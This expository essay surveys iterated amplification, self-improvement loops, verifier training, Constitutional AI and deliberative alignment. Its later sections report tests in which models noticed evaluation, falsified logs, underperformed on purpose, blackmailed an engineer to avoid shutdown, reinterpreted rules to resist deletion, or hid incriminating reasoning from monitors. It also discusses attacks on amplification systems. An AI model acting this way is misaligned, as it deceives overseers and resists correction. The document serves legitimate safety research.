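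The models' answers became less varied at the same time. After training, the models were more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within many. Song and colleagues attribute this to the grader failing to recognise some rare correct answers, so that training removes them and the model may settle on a wrong answer instead. Compute as Teacher reached a similar plateau once its rollouts mostly agreed.

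Better checking can postpone this. The grading methods often disagreed about which answers were good, so it helped to keep only the answers that passed all of them. For Qwen2-72B, the three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 points together. But these gains are small, and combining fixed tests cannot add a fact that none of them contains.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask how a model can learn from its own output, since training on that output cannot create information the model did not have. They answer that the model can already have information that takes a lot of computation to extract, and that training can reduce the computation needed.

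They call the process sharpening. The model gets a self-reward, which is any score computed from the model alone, and training shifts probability towards the answers with the highest score. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole answer y to question x under the original model:

r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always find it. Suppose a model starts an answer with "First" 60% of the time and with "Since" 40% of the time. After "First" it has three equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "Since" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing "First" because it is the more likely first word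 would therefore miss the most likely answer. Sampling many complete answers and comparing their probabilities would find it, and a model trained on the highest-scoring answers could then give it directly.

Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the highest-scoring answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. The cost of getting there depends on coverage, which they measure with

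C = average over questions of 1 / π_base(y* | x)

where y* is the highest-scoring answer. Since an answer with probability p takes 1/p attempts to appear on average, C is roughly the number of attempts a typical question needs. Hard questions dominate it. If y* has a probability of one in 20 on half the questions and one in 1,000 on the rest, C is 510.

The paper proves that if a method can only sample answers and read off their probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to C. Filtering samples and imitating the best of them comes close to this limit. The limit doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers, which can need far fewer samples for some simple classes of model because it can use what it learns from one answer to judge others.

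In the experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 answers beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it didn't always beat picking the most likely token at each step. Training one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on its own most likely answers raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 19% relative to the token-by-token method, and on school mathematics by under 2%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint, so they overstate the gain. Selection sometimes did worse than the token-by-token method. This happened with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, because short answers are more likely than long ones and the answers selected had too little reasoning.

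That failure points to a weakness in the theory. The theory concerns whether a model reaches the answer it scores highest, and cannot guarantee that this answer is right. If the model confidently scores a wrong answer highest, sharpening makes it give that answer more consistently.

### Training the verifier

If the writer's progress closes the gap, developers can try to widen it again by training the verifier too. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Proofs written in ordinary language often have no final answer for a program to check against a known one.

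Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. But the verifier could receive the full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if the faults it listed did not exist. So the researchers had mathematicians grade these lists of faults too, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

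The model that writes proofs also has to assess them. Before this training it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For properly formatted output, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-criticism)

The model receives a reward of 0 if it presents a worthless proof as perfect, but 0.24 if it gives that proof a score of 0 and explains the faults correctly. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model gets the most reward by looking for faults and repairing them before it finishes.

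As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and people took longer to grade them. The researchers then had the verifier analyze each proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, they decided whether it was real by a vote across several meta-verifications. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The researchers sent uncertain cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human grading entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion.

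This is amplification and distillation applied to judgement. Many slow checks produce a label, and the verifier is trained to reach the same verdict in a single check. Human graders set the initial standard, much as the person does in Christiano's scheme, and the model then extended it to proofs they had not graded. If the verifier missed a flaw in every check, the flawed proof would still receive a score of 1 and enter the next verifier's training data.

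The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the model itself, graded these proofs. The model used a great deal of computation to answer: a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision. These scores are for the final model only, so they don't show how much each iteration of training contributed or whether another would have helped.

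### Verifiers that learn from solutions

Developers can also train a verifier without paying mathematicians to grade its criticism. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model that cannot find the flaw in an argument often can when it has a correct solution to compare. They therefore use a verifier that sees the reference solution as the teacher in on-policy distillation, and the student verifier learns to give similar criticism without seeing it. A second reward trains the student to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

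The test used "Hard" problems, which Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and "Hardest" problems, which it had failed in all 32. The model wrote a solution and revised it up to 20 times in response to the verifier.

| Setting | Science, Hardest | Science, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| With the untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| With the trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
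| Qwen3-235B, one attempt | 8.0 | 23.6 |

With the trained verifier, the small model outperformed a single attempt by a model about 30 times larger. Gains were smaller in mathematics, where the trained verifier at most doubled performance compared with the untrained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising during revision while accuracy stayed flat, so the model was learning from context how to get higher scores. The name "Hardest" is a slight exaggeration, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt fails 32 times in a row about half the time.

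A meta-verifier like DeepSeek's had little effect in this setting. However, the comparison used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own meta-verifier, which was trained on expert grades, so it doesn't show how well the original method works.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the writer inside the loop. They took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded it when its final answer after revision was correct. The table gives its percentage success rate over both groups of mathematics problems.

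| Further training | First attempt | After 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of reference solutions | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Revising with its own criticism | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Revising with the trained verifier's criticism | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning gave no gain, so extra training time cannot explain the improvement. The model's first attempts got better even though the reward depended on the last attempt, which is what a distillation step is supposed to achieve. The model gained about six points of this seven-and-a-half-point improvement when it used only its own criticism. In this case, deliberation during training took a model past a plateau without a stronger teacher.

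But the model did not do so by reasoning alone, because every version in the table was rewarded for matching a known answer. The experiment also covered only one round of this training, so it doesn't show whether a second round would start from a higher level or whether the gap would have closed again. Methods called "self-improvement" often rely on outside help such as known answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeating automated loop and explicitly allows external verifiers and teacher models.

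### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito credits its models to Christiano's loop more openly than any other company. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes two alternating steps. The model uses extra computation to find better answers, for example by reasoning step by step, checking answers or sampling several of them, and is then trained to absorb the result. The company started from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models and released five versions in April 2025, after about 75 days of work. It said the method was not limited to fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, and that the overseer's intelligence did not cap the training signal.

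Four more models followed in July, three of them larger than any in the first release and one a new version at an existing size. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the largest matched the latest version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company attributes this to training that gives a signal for the reasoning itself as well as the final answer, so the model learns which line of thought to pursue and wanders less. It says training all eight models it had built cost under $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand experiments. This covers adapting the base models but not pre-training them, which other companies had already paid for.

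Even if these claims are all true, they do not show that the loop works. Deep Cogito compared its finished models with other companies', which differ in their data, their training and sometimes their starting points. To isolate the loop's effect, it would need to take one base model and compare several rounds with a single round of the same total length, using the same questions and computation. Neither announcement includes this comparison or the number of rounds the models went through. The company also spent money on both human-written and synthetic data, and the announcements do not separate their effects.

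Outside evidence doesn't settle how far repeated rounds can raise a model's ability. In November 2025, Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* presented an updated model as the best open-weight model from an American company. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* reported that the model was built on a DeepSeek base model, and reproduced a chart in which it averaged 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry lists no sources for the data used in the company's own training, so other researchers would struggle to repeat that training.

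Short chains are an ambiguous sign, because the models that Kaur and colleagues trained also wrote shorter answers but did worse than the original models at long token limits.

### Does the use of checkable rewards count against amplification?

Most developers instead train models with verifiable rewards. Wei Dai asked whether this reveals something about iterated amplification and distillation in general. Language models have learned from nearly everything people have written, yet companies do not seem able to improve them arbitrarily far by having them reason and then learn from their reasoning. The problem might be in today's models, or it might be in human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner can improve without limit by iteration alone.

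One reply is that each diagnosis is partly right. Present models have defects that developers can fix, but reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence, and observing something often takes far less effort than working it out. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, so a perfect reasoner with last week's readings would forecast less accurately than a mediocre one with this morning's. Christiano's random function is the extreme case, because reasoning alone cannot reveal its outputs.

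The same reply also points out that training with verifiable rewards contains much of the loop it seems to replace. A model works on a problem at length, often failing, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Later the model solves such problems faster, or in one attempt instead of twenty. It has compressed a long search into a quicker answer, as AlphaGo Zero's network did. However, a program picks out the good attempts, whereas Christiano wanted a person to judge them.

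People disagree about how far such compression can go. In a large space of possible ideas, a model has to start with some sense of which paths are promising. One participant thought that the many checkable problems in mathematics and programming could teach this sense up to the human range and somewhat beyond, but no further. Other critics argue that verifiable rewards only make a model more consistent, because the original model matches the trained one when both get enough attempts. Defenders answer that in some tests this takes thousands of attempts, if it happens at all, and that companies train on a far wider range of tasks than the critics used in their experiments.

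The industry's choice is weak evidence on Wei Dai's question, since companies would prefer a cheap and reliable check even if slower methods worked. Song and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they tested models that had only their own judgement to rely on, and progress stopped within three rounds. But the experiments used base models from 2024 and limited answers to 512 tokens. Their grading method was also fixed, whereas DeepSeek's verifier improved along with the proofs it graded.

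### Evidence from mathematics

Results from mathematics make it hard to defend the most pessimistic reading of Wei Dai's question, that language models simply reason too poorly. DeepSeek's model outscored every human contestant on the 2024 Putnam, using only its own criticism to revise its proofs.

Shao and colleagues began with a model already trained on reasoning in mathematics and code, then used mathematicians' scores to teach it to grade proofs. After that human feedback, the model could go a long way on its own judgement. The Putnam result is evidence against a ceiling below the best human competitors, at least for mathematics of that kind, but it can't show where a higher ceiling would be.

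Wu and Raghunathan's experiment better separates the effects of checkable feedback and deliberation. Further training on checkable answers alone did not improve the model, but training it to revise its answers, with the same kind of reward, improved even its first attempts. Checkable answers were therefore not enough for that model, but the experiment did not test deliberation without them.

Mathematics also suits both methods unusually well. A proof needs no new observations, so the missing-evidence objection hardly applies, and experts or a program can check whether it is right. Designing a city's transit system has neither advantage, because planners need facts about how people will travel that thinking alone can't supply, and nobody can quickly check whether the design is good.

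## Can reasoning about written principles become training data?

A program can check a proof, but it can't decide whether a model should help someone get into a neighbour's wifi network. For questions of conduct like this, developers can write down principles and have a model apply them slowly, by criticising its own reply or reasoning about them before it answers. They can then train the model to behave the same way without the extra steps.

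### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model work on its reply:

1. They asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
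2. They asked it to rewrite the reply without that content. It now advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.

They repeated these steps four times for each prompt, each time picking one of 16 written principles at random to guide the criticism and rewriting. Then they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the prompt followed by the revised reply, leaving out the first reply and the criticism. The paper's introduction describes training on the final revision only, but its account of the method includes the revisions from all four rounds.

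The amplification step calls the model nine times, once to write a reply and eight times to criticize and revise it. Fine-tuning is the distillation step, and afterward a single call is enough. The data covered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate. When the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model called its revised reply perfect in the second criticism, then objected in the fourth that it might be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children. For large models, skipping the criticism barely changed how harmless the revisions were, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking the model to revise its reply to follow a principle. Unguided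 revision did little in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, but here the instruction specifies what to remove.

A second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model judged which one better satisfied a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgments, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. This is also a kind of distillation, since the preference model learns to score a reply immediately in a way that reflects all 16 principles. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, it almost always gave the reply it chose a probability close to 100%. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so 98% counted as 60%. Without this limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

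Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. After the first stage alone, the model was less harmful than the original helpful model but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. After the second stage it was less harmful than both, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained an objection to evasive ones, whereas the people who made the older harm judgments had probably favoured evasive replies. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", which is another case of Goodhart's law.

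Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research. Anthropic has since replaced them with a constitution that describes Claude's intended character and says Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Anthropic now uses the constitution to generate training data in several ways, including a more elaborate version of criticism and revision.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with Constitutional AI sees revised replies and learns from verdicts, but never sees the principles behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that having to infer the rules from examples makes learning inefficient and leaves the model unsure about borderline cases. OpenAI's method instead includes reasoning about the rules in the training target. OpenAI calls its written safety rules a specification, and the method has five steps:

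1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the specification in the model's prompt, and have it reason about a request and answer it.
3. Have a judge model that can see the specification score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the specification from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as a reward.

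The fourth step uses the ordinary loss for imitating a reasoning trace, with the specification as privileged context. Because the traces refer to the rules, the model learns both what the rules are and how to apply them.

OpenAI's example is a request in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The decoded message asks for a payment method that the police cannot trace, for use on a porn site, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. OpenAI published only the response of o1, one of the models it trained this way, but suppose the request had been in the training data. With the rules on illicit behaviour in its prompt, the model might decode the message, conclude that it should not help people evade the law, and refuse. The judge would keep that attempt and reject another in which the model suggested a payment method.

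The developers would then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the successful reasoning and refusal from the coded request alone. During reinforcement learning, the model would attempt similar requests without seeing the rules and earn a higher reward for answers that complied with them. Amplification consists of reasoning with the specification in view and the judge's selection, while distillation is the fine-tuning without the specification. Unlike in most of the earlier examples, much of the teacher's advantage comes from the extra text in its prompt rather than from applying the model many times.

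The o1 trace shows the intended result. The model decoded the message letter by letter and considered that running such a site might be legal. It then recalled the rule against helping with wrongdoing, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

Ye and colleagues, who trained models on lessons from the models' own work, also applied their method to a prompt for classifying offensive text. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. After training, it scored 79.6% without the prompt. This shows that a model can absorb such instructions, but classifying other people's text is easier than following a rule when doing so has drawbacks.

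OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the method's effect.

A commenter on *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples) has run similar experiments that provide some evidence on the separate steps. Without the judge's filter, 80–90% of the traces still mentioned the relevant rules, and so did the trained model in familiar situations. But when the commenter trained the model on single replies and tested it in longer conversations, it might mention the relevant rules only about half the time, compared with 90% after filtering.

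### Conduct under test

It is easier to test whether a model refuses a dangerous request than whether it behaves honestly throughout a long task. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a stress test by Schoen and colleagues. It looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote comments such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and the researchers found that awareness of being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved. A low rate of misbehaviour in such a test may therefore not carry over to situations the model believes are real.

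OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) traced the origin of this awareness. During part of o3's capability training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote about being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI uses "metagaming" more broadly, for a model's reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. The table compares o3 late in that training with the released version, as percentages of attempts on three tests from the 2025 study.

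| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misbehaviour, before | Misbehaviour, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Underperforming so that OpenAI will deploy the model | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |

The near-disappearance of log falsification looks like a clear success. Awareness of the test does not obviously explain it, because the model also wrote much less about oversight. But the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down, and OpenAI cannot yet tell whether it did. On the second test, both metagaming and misbehaviour increased. The figures also reflect all the changes between the two versions, so they don't measure the effect of deliberative alignment alone.

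A model could pass safety training by predicting what the judge will reward, without adopting the specification's principles. If it answered wrongly at first, it might only need to improve those predictions. Its answers in training could be perfect whether or not it had adopted the principles.

### Can a model learn only the wording?

Training on reasoning text makes this worry more serious, because the model may learn to write approved reasoning without being guided by it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model trained on traces in which a model cites a rule and then refuses may learn to refuse for some reason other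 than the rule.

The form of a model's reasoning is fairly easy to change. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models on only 240 examples and found that they became meaningfully better at following instructions about what their reasoning should look like. Changing a model's behavior seems harder. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests. When given one of these requests eight times, they often answered safely more than half the time.

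The trained student's internal activations were more like those of the same model before training when it processed unsafe answers than when it processed safe ones. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had the least similar activations reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, though it lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%. This suggests the old behaviour survived alongside the new reasoning. But similar activations do not prove where an answer came from, and these students were much smaller than the models OpenAI trains.

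A model can also cite a rule while breaking it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on a bare list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In an example from The Decoder, a model treats its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule is supposed to prevent. Explaining the values behind the rules cut such misuse from 20% to 2% in one model and from 6% to 0% in another. Adding more detailed rules instead cut it to 12% and 2%, respectively.

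Grading a model's reasoning trace during reinforcement learning is more dangerous than training the model beforehand to imitate good traces. If nobody grades the trace, the model has little incentive to hide anything in it. OpenAI adds that training then favours reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers, so the trace tends to be informative. If a judge penalises incriminating reasoning, the model may omit it and still misbehave, as OpenAI has observed. The final step of deliberative alignment can avoid this by judging only the answer.

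In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that judges had seen reasoning traces during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. (CoT stands for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning.) The company found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful for monitoring.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes a failure that the published evidence would not reveal. If 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the judge marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while OpenAI's overall measure of monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer put the probability that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. Redwood also notes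 that the traces can change even when the judge sees only the answers, and that models trained on older models' output may inherit their faults, so keeping the judge away from the traces may not be enough.

Researchers disagree about how much training on reasoning text is acceptable. One participant in the discussion of opaque reasoning favours selecting readable traces that discuss the specification. Another accepts this only for important purposes such as alignment, in small amounts and early in training, before the model knows much about its situation. They would select from reasoning the model already produces, not rewrite it. A third, commenting on Redwood's review, worries that even imitation could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but guesses that this matters little if the imitation training comes before reinforcement learning.

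### Evidence from unfamiliar situations

A model that has learned only to recite approved reasoning should behave well in situations like those in its training data and worse elsewhere. Several studies from 2026 use this prediction to test whether a model has learned more than recitation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically. In one, a model managing company email learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail the engineer. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured its average rate of misconduct in three such scenarios, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

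| Training data | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 3 |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1 |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting step | 19 |

Training on good actions alone helped much less than training on good actions with reasons. To get the reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The reasons were in the visible reply, and the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. A developer can therefore teach a model to give reasons without training on its reasoning traces.

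The advice data is better evidence against mere recitation. In this data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises them, while in the tests Claude has to act for itself. Yet training on it worked as well as training on scenarios resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The last two rows also give unusually direct evidence that amplification can improve conduct. Training achieved little without the final step, in which Claude compared its draft advice with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the draft.

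Training on scenarios close to a test can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even their broader tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Li and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss a specification and the reasons for it, before any fine-tuning on behavior. They compared this method with the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. In a small experiment, the reasons given in the documents affected how the models generalized. Two models were trained on different documents and then learned the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed the preferences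 to valuing affordable products, and the other to liking American culture. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

In the main test, models acted as a company email agent that might soon be replaced. They had trained only on short conversations. The table shows how often they took harmful actions, in percent.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on reasoning and replies | Documents first, then fine-tuning |
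|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Models that read the documents and then trained on replies without reasoning traces also did better than models trained on traces alone. This weakens the case that a developer has to write a model's reasoning to influence it. But with up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with either method. The comparison also left out the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. The Decoder notes that the researchers did not test whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, and that they studied only one kind of misconduct.

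OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result with a related method. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, and another on documents about systems that choose the wrong one. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, they behaved about equally well, on average, when working as agents and showed few consistent differences in conversation.

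Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. Their documents explained the constitution, while OpenAI's described particular scenarios. Their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's included no safety tasks. Either difference could explain the different results, and neither study tested them separately.

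### Reasoning that people cannot read

These methods may have to change if future models reason in internal vectors or in text that has drifted far from human language. *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* points out that developers could then no longer write reasoning traces for a model to imitate. They could still train on answers with the reasoning left blank, but the model might behave differently once it reasoned again.

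A version of deliberative alignment might still work. One commenter suggests recording the internal activations that a model produces with the specification in its prompt, then training it to reproduce those activations and the answer without the specification. Reinforcement learning could continue as before, since it needs only the answers. But developers could no longer select traces that apply the rules properly, or see why a model had refused.

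Another possibility is to translate between activations and text. One participant estimates that expressing a single activation accurately might take about a thousand tokens. Others doubt that a good translation will always exist, since people may not have words for some of the computation. If the translator is a copy of the model, it might also help the model hide its reasoning.

Monitoring would suffer most without readable reasoning traces. Even with them, OpenAI's researchers had to read many by hand before they noticed that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. Developers could still teach principles through documents and visible explanations, as Li and Kutasov and their colleagues did. But they would have to judge the results from behaviour alone, which may look the same whether a model is following its principles or trying to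 satisfy a suspected grader.

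## Does the loop preserve the intentions it started from?

Iterated amplification makes it even harder to judge a model's intentions from its behaviour, because the later models are meant to work on questions whose answers people cannot judge. Nobody could check the last model in the series by reading its answers, so Christiano's case for trusting it depends on showing that no step of the loop introduces bad intentions.

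### An argument by induction

Write T(A) for the claim that policy A is trustworthy. The argument has three premises:

1. T(A₀): the first policy is trustworthy.
2. If T(Aₙ), then T(Amp(Aₙ)): amplifying a trustworthy policy gives a trustworthy team.
3. If T(Amp(Aₙ)), then T(Aₙ₊₁): a model distilled from a trustworthy team is trustworthy.

If all three hold, so does T(Aₙ) for every n, however many rounds the developers run.

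The first premise looks the easiest to make true. The loop can start with a person working alone, so the developers mainly need that person to be trustworthy.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates the second premise with a personal assistant. A person trains a model to do an assistant's work as they would do it themselves, then assigns one copy to schedule the client's meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the budget. Each copy still acts as a human assistant would, so "we can hope" that the team does too. For the premise to hold, the way the copies are combined must never lead them to work towards something the person did not want.

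The third premise requires the student to behave as the team would, without picking up new goals or losing important parts of what the person values. Christiano adds that the teacher must be smart enough, relative to the student, to notice if this goes wrong. The teacher gets its intelligence from amplification, so an amplification procedure that adds too little ability can make distillation unsafe even if the procedure itself is harmless.

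The trustworthiness Christiano usually has in mind here is corrigibility, which roughly means helping users as well as one can while keeping them in control. A corrigible assistant can still make mistakes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to make some money, and it breaks into a bank because it does not know that the user would object. Christiano would call this a failure of competence, but hiding the break-in to keep the user from stopping it would be incorrigible.

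Christiano hopes that corrigibility corrects itself. A policy that has drifted slightly but still wants to keep people informed will help them find and fix the drift. A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows how much depends on this. Let dₙ be the distance between policy n and the original intentions, e the new drift that each round adds, and r the factor by which a round multiplies the drift already present:

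dₙ₊₁ = r dₙ + e

In a simple model, each round multiplies the existing drift by r and adds new drift e. If drift starts at zero and e is 1, drift never exceeds 2 when r is 0.5. After 20 rounds, it reaches 20 when r is 1 and about 187 when r is 1.2. The strict inductive argument assumes that e is zero, which no real training process is likely to achieve. A practical version needs r to be below 1 so that drift stays bounded.

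### Can trustworthy parts form an untrustworthy whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against the second premise in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. Yudkowsky started from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If the room can understand Chinese although the person inside cannot, then the person does not influence what the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, good people could operate the parts of a huge computer without their goodness affecting what it computes.

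Yudkowsky then asked whether a long series of copies of an agent could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses calculus. Each copy works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. The relativity textbook raised a similar doubt about ability, but Yudkowsky was also concerned with control. Copies that do not understand the method cannot tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. If they succeed only by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot guide what the system does.

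Christiano thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for highly rated actions, which can find actions that get high ratings by deceiving the rater. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them into more capable systems without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that trustworthy agents could still together carry out a harmful search, in which case the method would have achieved nothing. He thought the real disagreement was about how well intellectual work can be split up, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

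People can easily build a harmful search by accident. In March 2018, Christiano's post *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. One entrant, Eric Langlois, pointed out that a person might ask one copy what an action would lead to, ask another how good that outcome would be, and repeat both questions for many actions. Each question is harmless, but together they form a search that favours any outcome the person wrongly rates as good. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) mentions another pressure that can arise without anyone intending it, memetic selection, in which ideas spread through a tree of people because they are catchy.

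Langlois won $3,000 for a separate point about meta-execution, in which each copy sees only a few short messages. Meta-execution can run any computer program, so an attacker could write an input that describes a program, and the copies might carry it out together without any of them seeing anything suspicious. Attackers do something similar to ordinary software when they chain together fragments of its own code. William Saunders added that restricting what each copy sees may make such an input harder to detect, so a measure that protects individual copies could weaken the whole system.

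*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objects that the scheme depends on a series of plausible claims, and that nobody has a model of human reasoning under which they could be proved. Christiano replied that he does not need to show that the system reasons in some ideal way, only that deliberation can become smarter without introducing bad optimisation. He compared the system to a toaster, which he could reasonably use after watching an engineer build it and seeing it make toast, without a theory of how engineers think. A commenter answered that a learned imitation of a person is much harder to check than a toaster. That seems right, and it means that much of the case for the scheme depends on methods for inspecting trained models.

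### An overseer who sees only small pieces

Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small for security, because a long document might contain something that manipulates its reader, and a copy that sees only a few words at a time is harder to manipulate. But Wei Dai argued that splitting a request well takes common sense, which people may lose when they see only fragments, much as the translator did.

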